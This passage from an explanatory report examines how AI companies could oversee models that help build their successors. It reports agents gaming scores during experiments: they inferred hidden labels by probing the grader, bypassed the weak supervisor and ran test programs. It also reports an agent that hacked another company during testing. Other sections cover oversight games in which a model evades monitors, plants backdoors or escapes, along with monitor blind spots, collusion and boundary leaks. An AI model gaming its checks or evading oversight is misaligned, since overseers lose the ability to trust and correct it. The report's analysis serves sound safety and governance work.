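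The researchers then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this idea as the agents' most effective method, but according to the detailed account by Wen and colleagues, it had achieved a PGR of 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 was apparently never tried at that scale. The trial gives no evidence that the agents' ideas are useful for large models, but a single attempt can't rule that out, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they used the idea poorly.

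The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent ignored the weak supervisor after noticing that the most common answer was usually correct. On programming problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some worked out the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose or fell. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found. They could recognise it because they knew what a legitimate solution would look like.

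A follow-up in August came closer to having one model prepare its successor. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score on the relevant benchmarks. The released model, which went through Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%.

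This is strong evidence that a weaker model can do useful safety work on a stronger one when benchmarks exist. But the experiment covered only those ten problems, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. A version of the full report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

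In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made a related series of experiments on smaller models easier to check. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it. The agent could not change the paper after seeing the results, so it could not invent a justification to fit them. A monitor then compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed. A person could therefore find out what an agent had tried by reading a few pages.

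### Who can verify research that is hard to score

In both experiments, the agents and the researchers could use a numerical score to judge whether an idea had worked. Much of the research that companies need for safety has no such score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish "crisp" tasks, on which experts reliably agree about what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

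Suppose a company tests a successor for deception and finds none. Somebody must decide whether the model will also be honest once it runs the company's research. The result is easy to confirm, but its meaning depends on whether the model recognised the test, whether the test resembles real work, and what the testers failed to try. Researchers normally discover that they have misinterpreted a result when later experiments contradict it, but by then the company may already have put the model to work.

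Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-written research could contain more errors that reviewers miss, even if no model is trying to sabotage it. Training rewards models for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person would rarely think to look for, such as naming a file in a way that reveals to a model that it is being tested.

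Nobody can act as a final authority on work of this kind. Expert reviewers are probably the best available, but the company needs to know how often they are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring this on problems with known answers. Non-experts could use AI help to judge work that experts can already assess, or reviewers could examine finished research that the model hasn't seen. They also propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team uses AI to look for them. These exercises would measure how easily people are misled on problems that somebody can solve, but they could not establish that people would do as well on research no expert understands.

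Breaking a question into smaller ones may help, as it does in debate, but a person still has to judge some of the pieces and combine them. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly suggesting that a successor is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, that chance could be about one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues find that existing methods of scalable oversight don't deal with this problem satisfactorily.

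### When author and checker share their mistakes

An AI checker that resembles the model whose work it checks may overlook the same flaws, because the two may share training data, methods or even weights. Suppose agents produce 1,000 experiments, 100 of which have a serious flaw. A checker that catches 80% of flaws would miss 20. But if 60 of the flaws come from misconceptions that the checker shares with the agents, and it catches only 10% of those and 80% of the other 40, it would miss 54 of the shared flaws and 8 of the others, or 62 in total.

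A second copy of the same checker would help very little. If it caught the remaining flaws at the same rates, about 50 of the 62 would still escape. A checker that didn't share the misconceptions and caught 80% of all flaws would leave about 12. This is one reason to use a monitor from a second provider, though two companies' models may have learned from much the same text.

The example also shows how a company could overestimate its checker. The checker might catch 80% of the flaws that people planted to test it, but it would catch only 38% of the agents' own flaws. A fair test has to include mistakes that the agents made and that people found without the checker.

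Bowkis and colleagues base their concern about overlapping errors on how companies build models, and do not measure the overlap. But using similar models to check each other is common. In the August experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 powered most of the agents and also monitored them for cheating. It flagged 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%). This figure is best read as a minimum, because the monitor may have missed some cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of it, because this model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, though a later model might not.

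Human reviewers share blind spots too, so adding more people with the same training is likely to miss the same problems. But people and models probably miss different things, so human review can be valuable even when the person is less skilled than the model.

### Errors across generations of models

A company that uses each model to check the next one depends on the whole chain. Suppose that a safety property, such as reporting one's own mistakes honestly, survives each new generation with probability 0.95. If the generations are independent, the property survives ten of them with probability:

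0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A method that looks reliable at each step thus fails two times in five over the whole chain. For a 95% chance of getting through ten generations, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Establishing a success rate that high would take hundreds of trials, but a company trains each successor only once or a few times.

The calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent, which is a strong assumption. If each step has a 5% chance of failure but the failures are linked, the chance that all ten steps succeed could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. It is highest when a single hidden flaw ruins either every generation or none, and the company may then get no warning from models that appear to work. The calculation also assumes that nobody notices and restores a lost property. Repair would improve the odds, and a growing gap between checker and successor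 would worsen them.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate the chances from experiments. They had models of different strengths play four games in which a "Guard" tried to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. They rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which a player's chance of winning depends on the difference between two ratings:

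*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₕ − *E*₉) / 400))

Here *E*ₕ is Houdini's rating at the game and *E*₉ is the Guard's. Each wins half the time when their ratings are equal, and the Guard wins about one time in eleven when its rating is 400 points lower. A model also has a general rating, which measures its overall ability. The researchers estimated how skill at each game changes as this general rating rises.

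They then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger model is trusted to check the next one. Adding steps makes the gap in ability at each step smaller, but every step has to succeed. The following invented example shows the trade-off. The final model is 400 points stronger than the first checker in general ability, and the Guard has a 300-point advantage at the game when both sides are equally able.

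| Number of steps | Gap in ability at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 200 | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 100 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 50 | 81% | 18% |

Two steps are best here, and eight are much worse than one, so adding intermediate models does not always improve safety. If the Guard had no advantage over an equally capable opponent, a single step would be best.

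For their own games, Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of success with the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
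| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The result for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing. In all four games, the chances fell further when the final model was even stronger.

These percentages do not estimate the chance that a real company will lose control of its models. The games were simple, the researchers instructed the models to misbehave, people could often spot the harmful code, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. The more useful finding is that the games differed in who benefited from greater ability. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from greater ability than checkers did, mainly because more capable attackers more often wrote harmful changes that worked. A company could look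 for checking tasks where greater ability helps the checker more, as it did in Debate.

Engels and colleagues also calculate how long control would last if every failure were permanent. With a 5% chance of failure per generation, the chance of having avoided failure drops to one half after about 13.5 generations. That would take nearly seven years if generations were six months apart, but less than three and a half if they were three months apart. Faster development would shorten the time even if the checks were no worse.

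### What a system can prove about its successor

Another approach would have each model prove its successor safe before building it, in the manner of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A correct proof would not have a 5% failure rate, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what such a model could prove.

Let *T* be a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □*P* mean "*T* proves *P*". Löb's theorem states:

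If *T* proves (□*P* → *P*), then *T* proves *P*.

The statement in brackets means that if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true. The theorem implies that *T* can prove this statement only for each *P* that it can already prove. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove the general rule that whatever it proves is true.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies Löb's theorem to AI systems that build successors. Suppose a model acts only after proving in a formal system *T* that the action is safe, and is to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor in advance, the model must prove that every action the successor proves safe really is safe. It can't tell which actions those will be, so it needs a general proof in *T* that whatever *T* proves is true, and Löb's theorem rules out such a proof.

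The model could approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, because a stronger system can sometimes prove a weaker one reliable. That successor could then approve only a still weaker one, and eventually there would be no axioms left to give up. "Tiling" refers to the hope that each system could pass on its full standards, like a pattern of identical tiles. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares describe partial solutions and explain that the model needs a general guarantee because it can't predict everything a much smarter successor would do.

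The theorem rules out blanket approval, by proof, of a successor that reasons as powerfully as the model that built it. It does not show that successors will be unsafe, and anyone can still check a successor's work piece by piece by verifying each proof it supplies. Companies rely on tests and statistical evidence rather than such proofs, so the theorem does not limit them today. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove another limit: no general procedure can decide whether any given self-modification is an improvement.

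A more immediate problem arises when a system can edit its own safeguards. Pu and colleagues warn that if an improvement procedure can also change the procedures for auditing its work or undoing a change, later revisions may undermine oversight. Suppose a rule requires a person to approve every change to the training code, but an agent can edit the file that contains the rule. A second rule protecting that file does not help if the agent can edit that rule too. Something the agent cannot change has to enforce the rule, which might be a set of separate computers whose access keys only certain people hold.

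The experiments by Chen and colleagues included a small boundary of this kind. The operating system kept some of the test data out of the agents' reach. A separate program scored only methods that the monitor had approved, and an approval lapsed if the agent edited the code. The April experiment shows how information can leak through a boundary. The correct labels were on a server that the agents did not control, but the scores it returned gave them enough information to work out some of the labels. A boundary also enforces whatever the approver decides, so it cannot make up for an approver who doesn't understand the change.

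### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proof may be more useful for building such boundaries than for certifying a whole model. An agent writes a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step. The part of the program that must be correct is small enough for experts to study closely. The check works even if the proof's author is careless, dishonest or far cleverer than any reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues note that models have written convincing but false proofs in ordinary prose. A proof assistant would reject these. It also avoids shared misconceptions, because it applies fixed rules of logic and hasn't learned from the same data as the author.

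People no longer have to check the reasoning, but they still have to check the specification, the exact statement being proved. Suppose an agent supplies a program that sorts lists, with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets this specification. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Checking the proof would not reveal this omission, because the proof is correct.

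A gap in a one-line specification is easy to spot. A specification for part of a training system, however, might run to many pages, use definitions that an agent wrote, and assume that the hardware works as described. Reviewers would still have much less to read than if they checked all the code and reasoning, but if they misunderstood one definition, the whole proof could be irrelevant. Having the same agent write both the program and the specification would be risky, because it could leave the same thing out of both.

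Rules about the development process may be the easiest to specify. A company might want proof that a training run cannot start without a valid approval, or that agents cannot alter the record of what they did. A proof about a grader could show that every program it passed had completed all the tests, but not that the tests were good.

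## Decision points and the power to stop inside AI companies

A computer can block a training run that lacks valid approval, but a company still has to decide who may approve the run and when that person must refuse. AI companies answer these questions in their safety frameworks, published rules that set out which capabilities or events trigger which safeguards. Some laws now require companies to publish a framework, but the companies write the rules themselves and can change them.

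A rule of this kind needs a measured quantity, a threshold, a response when the quantity passes the threshold, and a person with the authority to enforce that response. Suppose a company promises to start no new training run while more than 20% of the recent changes to its training code lack a human review. An engineer counts the unreviewed changes each week, and the head of safety can lock the computers. The rule fails if a single click counts as a review, because the unreviewed share will then stay near zero even if nobody reads the changes. It also fails if the company promises only to "consider further steps" above 20%, or if the head of safety needs permission from the executive whose product is behind schedule.

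### What triggers a response at three companies

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research and development to its framework in October 2024 and has redefined it several times since. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company can reach the threshold in two ways. Its models may become able to "fully substitute" for all of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. Or the company may observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to greater acceleration. This doubling is an acceleration threshold, a preset rate of AI-driven progress at which a framework requires further action.

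OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have helped in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement, such as that from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

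The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, also has two levels. A model reaches one when its use in AI development has resulted in progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the other when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

| Company and level | Trigger | What follows |
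|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all research staff, or AI-driven progress doubles | More logging, testing and security research, and an outside review if the public risk report omits important evidence |
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a skilled assistant | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman researcher, or progress runs at five times the 2024 pace for months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
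| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI speeds up progress substantially | Stronger security, and a review of the safety argument before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any team that improves AI | Stronger security still, and the same review |

The same event could require one company to act but not another. If AI doubled the pace of progress for several months, Anthropic would reach its threshold, OpenAI would fall far short of its fivefold test, and Google would have to decide whether a doubling is substantial. Only OpenAI's Critical level leads directly to a halt, and OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

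OpenAI's speed test would also be late to confirm a speedup. The company gives four weeks per generation as an example of the fivefold pace. If "several months" means at least three, OpenAI could produce about three successors at that pace before the test confirmed the speedup. A superhuman research agent would be an earlier sign, but people would first have to agree that the agent was superhuman.

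### When Anthropic would have to delay

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training above a certain level of capability unless it could be sure that the AI would be safe. It then replaced this promise with more flexible responses. According to Semafor, one executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic argues in the policy that if a careful developer pauses and others don't, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is serious, but every company near the frontier can make it about the others. If they all accept it, nobody stops first, which is the main reason for proposals to coordinate pauses.

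Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a model above the threshold or will soon have one, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and must delay until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make such an argument. It must then match those competitors' safety and delay until it does.

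Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and its safety measures are weak or unknown, which is probably the most likely situation in a race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even in cases the policy doesn't cover. It also admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't by itself stop anything. The company plans to respond by logging all critical AI development and having AI analyse the logs, testing its models' behaviour more systematically, and funding unusually ambitious security research. It calls the logging goal "eyes on everything". The logs would help investigators a good deal, though AI systems would do most of the reviewing.

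Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to hold the company to its mission. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which is useful but hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

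### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The doubling in Anthropic's rule refers to AI capabilities as a whole. In February 2026, the company described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either twice the progress or twice the researchers' productivity, and it clarified the wording in April.

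These conditions are very different. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a year and methods become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of this growth into one, so the scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing power still tripled, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers would need to be more than three times as productive to achieve this if they also had to wait for experiments.

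The July version also covers the case where AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose a company's progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, but AI keeps it at the old rate. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the two effects could continue to cancel each other out. This makes sense for a rule meant to detect runaway acceleration, but less sense as a guide to oversight, because agents could by then be doing most of the research, and people could have lost track of it, without any change in the overall pace.

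Put formally, let *v* be the current rate of progress, *v*ₚ the fastest rate the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, and *v*₀ the rate it would expect today without AI. The doubling condition is:

*v* ≥ 2 × max(*v*ₚ, *v*₀)

Anthropic has to estimate all three numbers itself. It admits in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

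In August, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that its research had sped up considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident than before that it was still below the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also wrote that it was plausible "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

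According to Brinsa, when METR examined the private figures, one leading indicator showed an acceleration of 1.97. This is 1.5% short of a doubling, a much smaller difference than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the public statement was literally accurate but a reader could easily have concluded from it that the threshold was still some way off.

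METR published its review of the report's section on automated research on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger does. METR had been harsher about the February report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

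In the same week as the November review, Anthropic stated in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra quotes this statement but thinks the company has already crossed the threshold, based on METR's separate estimate that Anthropic's progress has been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. As the table shows, whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on the comparison used.

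| Comparison | Acceleration | Has progress doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 | No |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | No |
| The same estimate to the nearest whole number | 2 | Yes |
| METR's 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | Uncertain |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 | No |
| METR's main estimate, compared with the pace expected without AI | 1.6 | No |

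The last row uses METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Without AI, the pace would then be about 1.18 times the earlier one (1.9 ÷ 1.18 is roughly 1.6). Because the July definition also requires doubling this rate, the company would have to reach about 2.4 times its earlier pace. METR's baseline also doesn't match the rule's, because METR compares recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the rule refers to the fastest sustained stretch. Brinsa notes that a relatively slow period before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it is.

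Cotra's reading is still defensible, because the rule also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects. A company that measures 1.9 while its models keep improving might well expect 2 or more from the next one. On the strictest reading of the evidence available to outsiders, the threshold has probably not been met, but a different baseline or one more model could change that.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Brinsa also reports that McCandlish thought the details Anthropic removed from METR's report were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. Even if that is true, the same people decide whether the company has crossed the threshold and how much of the evidence others can see.

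A company could reduce this discretion by fixing the data, the baseline and the burden of proof in advance. A rule that took effect once the upper end of METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reached 2 would already apply. A rule that waited for the lower end to reach 2 would not apply until the central estimate was about 2.5, if the interval kept the same proportions. Anthropic's policy specifies neither rule, though the company suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

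### Giving outsiders part of the authority

In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) propose taking some of these decisions away from the company. They work with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They argue that the rules for nuclear power, aviation and finance assume that people can understand the work, follow its pace and hold someone accountable for it, and that recursive self-improvement undermines all three assumptions. They see no prospect of a verified moratorium, so they describe how the research might continue under supervision.

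In one proposed scheme, a research model works in a sealed environment and can act on the outside world only through a gateway, which is ordinary software rather than an AI model. The gateway carries out only operations that people have approved in advance, and it can stop the model at any moment. The model therefore can't propose one action and run another, or ignore an order to halt. The gateway also records each operation, and a copy of the record goes outside the company.

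Before each project, human researchers sort the actions they expect into risk tiers. Routine work goes ahead at full speed. People have to approve a written case for anything harder to reverse, such as a change to the training process or to the tests the successor must pass.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which actions count as routine | Human researchers at the company, before the project starts |
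| Whether a routine action goes ahead | A monitor from the same company, while another company's monitor checks a sample |
| Whether a riskier action goes ahead | People who read the written case, with the agreement of the other company's monitor |
| Whether to create or promote a successor model | A person, in every case |
| Whether to freeze the work | Any monitor, on its own judgement |
| Whether to lift a freeze | A person from an outside review panel |

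The monitor from the same company as the research model has roughly the same abilities as that model, so it can check everything, but it may share the model's blind spots or collude with it. The other company's monitor is meant to compensate for these weaknesses, and it reports to the outside panel instead of the developer. The panel reports to a new government body and can bypass the company's board.

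The scheme's most important feature is that it makes work easy to stop and hard to restart. Under Anthropic's policy, an officer who wants to stop a project has to win an argument against colleagues who want to continue, whereas under this scheme the work has already stopped and those colleagues have to persuade an outsider that it is safe to resume.

False alarms could cause long delays under this arrangement. Suppose a company's agents take 500,000 actions a day and its monitors wrongly freeze one action in 100,000. That is five false alarms a day, and if the outside panel needs two hours to lift each freeze, research stops for ten hours. To keep false alarms to one a week, the company would need monitors that wrongly freeze no more than one action in 3.5 million. A company under pressure would be tempted to make its monitors less sensitive, so the panel would need some say over the settings.

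Much also depends on how people sort actions into tiers. If the other company's monitor checks 5% of routine actions, it has a 5% chance of seeing a single harmful action that people have misclassified as routine. If the harm takes 20 such actions, the monitor has a 64% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), though it may not recognise one small step as part of something dangerous. Researchers would have to foresee which combinations of harmless-looking actions matter, and they become less likely to know this as agents take over the details.

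Ginns and colleagues tested their structure on five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI systems have done in real experiments. It stopped three before they took effect, but not the other two. The exercise is useful because the designers included cases that their structure could not prevent. But five chosen cases can't show how often the structure would fail, and the exercise assumes that every monitor and reviewer does what the design requires. A live trial, with people trying to get harmful changes past the gateway, would be much stronger evidence.

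Nobody has shown that a company would agree to this arrangement. It would have to let a competitor's model read its most valuable research, and Ginns and colleagues accept that this requires either a willing company or a law that compels it. A competitor could also gain from freezing a rival's work, which is another reason to give the final decision to a panel that neither company controls.

### How quickly someone has to respond

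An objection cannot change a decision if nobody reads it in time. In a mathematics conference that Google DeepMind simulated, nobody read the complaints until the event was over, so even justified complaints could only have helped the organisers plan the next conference.

Research with agents leaves less room for delay in stopping a run, because later work builds on earlier work. Suppose an agent that makes 200 changes an hour goes wrong at midnight. A monitor with the authority to freeze the run within a second would limit the damage to a change or two. If the monitor detects the problem just as fast but can only send an alert, and an engineer reads it at eight in the morning, the agent will have made 1,600 changes by then, and other agents may have trained models on the results.

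Delays at company level are much longer. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. If a new internal model is significantly riskier than those already analysed, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days, but the 30 days start only when the company decides that it is. METR's view that the July models might have crossed the threshold became public 16 weeks after the date on which the report assessed them. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it previously made in about seven months.

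Slow publication would matter less if the company had an internal rule that took effect immediately. A slow, careful review is the right way to decide whether to resume a frozen project, but a poor way to decide whether to freeze one, because the models under discussion may already be helping to train the next ones.

### Commercial pressure on the people who can say stop

Executives who halt a successor model may put the company at risk. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to go public, each hoping that being first will give it an advantage with investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's share-offering documents to mean that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. He puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If he is right, a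 long halt would interrupt the work investors are paying for.

He also concludes that the founders will control the company indefinitely through a special class of shares and can, together with the employees, overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, but its power to stop something the founders want looks limited.

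Anthropic's IPO filing warns investors that the company's own technology could put humanity at risk, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors in the filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But a warning to shareholders doesn't oblige anyone at the company to act on it.

Companies have nevertheless held back, even at some disadvantage to themselves. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said it had no plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one, though it was not slowing development broadly. OpenAI went further that month. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the company said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training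 systems, after one of its agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. Executives can therefore withhold a model or slow development, and sometimes do, but it was an embarrassing incident that prompted OpenAI's decision, and a threshold is supposed to prompt such a decision before an incident happens.

Staff are another possible check. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, to accept anonymous reports of breaches, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns publicly. These commitments don't let an employee halt a training run, but they make it harder for executives to ignore a problem that many colleagues can see.

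## Outside auditors and legal duties

Employees often see a problem before anyone else does, but they depend on the company for their salaries and may own shares in it. Investors, governments and the public need to hear from outside auditors without those financial ties. These auditors start out knowing very little about the work, and at present the company mostly decides how much to show them.

### What an auditor has to see

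Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a company would have caught the faulty grader that rewards cheating. The company might report publicly that its staff review every grader. To find out whether those reviews work, the outsider has to test the grader's code, ask the engineer who approved it how it can fail, and look up how many other graders that engineer approved in the same week. An outsider who finds the fault must be free to tell people about it.

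Existing standards require much less. AEF-1, a voluntary checklist for outside evaluators, sets conditions for access to models, data and documents, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who wrote it. Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certifying auditors check that a company has management processes, but not whether its staff understand their work.

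Freedom to publish matters most when a company uses several auditors. Suppose each auditor judges a company's oversight correctly 80% of the time, and readers start out 50% confident that the oversight is adequate. One favourable report should raise their confidence to 80%. But if the company hires three auditors and can block any report it dislikes, readers learn only that at least one report was favourable. If the auditors' errors are independent, at least one report would be favourable 99% of the time with adequate oversight and 49% of the time without it, so readers' confidence should rise only to 67%.

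### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is the best example of what outsiders can currently get. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, took about 1,100 staff hours and included about fifteen interviews.

According to METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic provided data on the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa reports that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. It found a simple record of when each model became available to most employees especially useful, because this let it include models that the public never received. Anyone who tracks only public releases would miss these models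 and any research they had already helped with.

METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason, which METR quotes, was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

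Two other details show how much this kind of audit depends on goodwill. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the audit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism even if nobody threatens it.

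### What a reader can still infer

METR published both its conclusion and its uncertainty. Most but not all of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) left out some of this caution in its one-sentence summary, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

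There are also some reasons to trust the judgement behind the redactions. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their expectations are less likely to have biased them towards finding one. Anthropic, which has seen all the evidence, broadly agrees with the conclusions, though this is weaker support because the company also supplied the evidence.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Redaction does more harm when evidence is this ambiguous, because readers can't judge whether they agree with the auditor's interpretation. If the evidence had only one reasonable interpretation, they could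 rely on an honest auditor to report it.

The biggest loss from Anthropic's redactions is METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Governments that want to know how long they have to prepare can't see the analysis behind that finding, so they have to take METR's word for it.

### Agreement for reasons that may not last

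Two weeks earlier, METR had published a smaller review of a different part of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions in high-stakes work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

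METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had claimed. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

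METR had reasoned similarly in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests showed that the model could not do research in key areas, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed, so outside review can at least improve what a company publishes.

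In both cases, outsiders accepted the company's conclusion because the models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. That argument becomes less convincing with each more capable successor. Once it no longer holds, the conclusion will have to rest on good evidence that the safeguards work, and METR did not find enough of that evidence in either report.

### Embedded auditors

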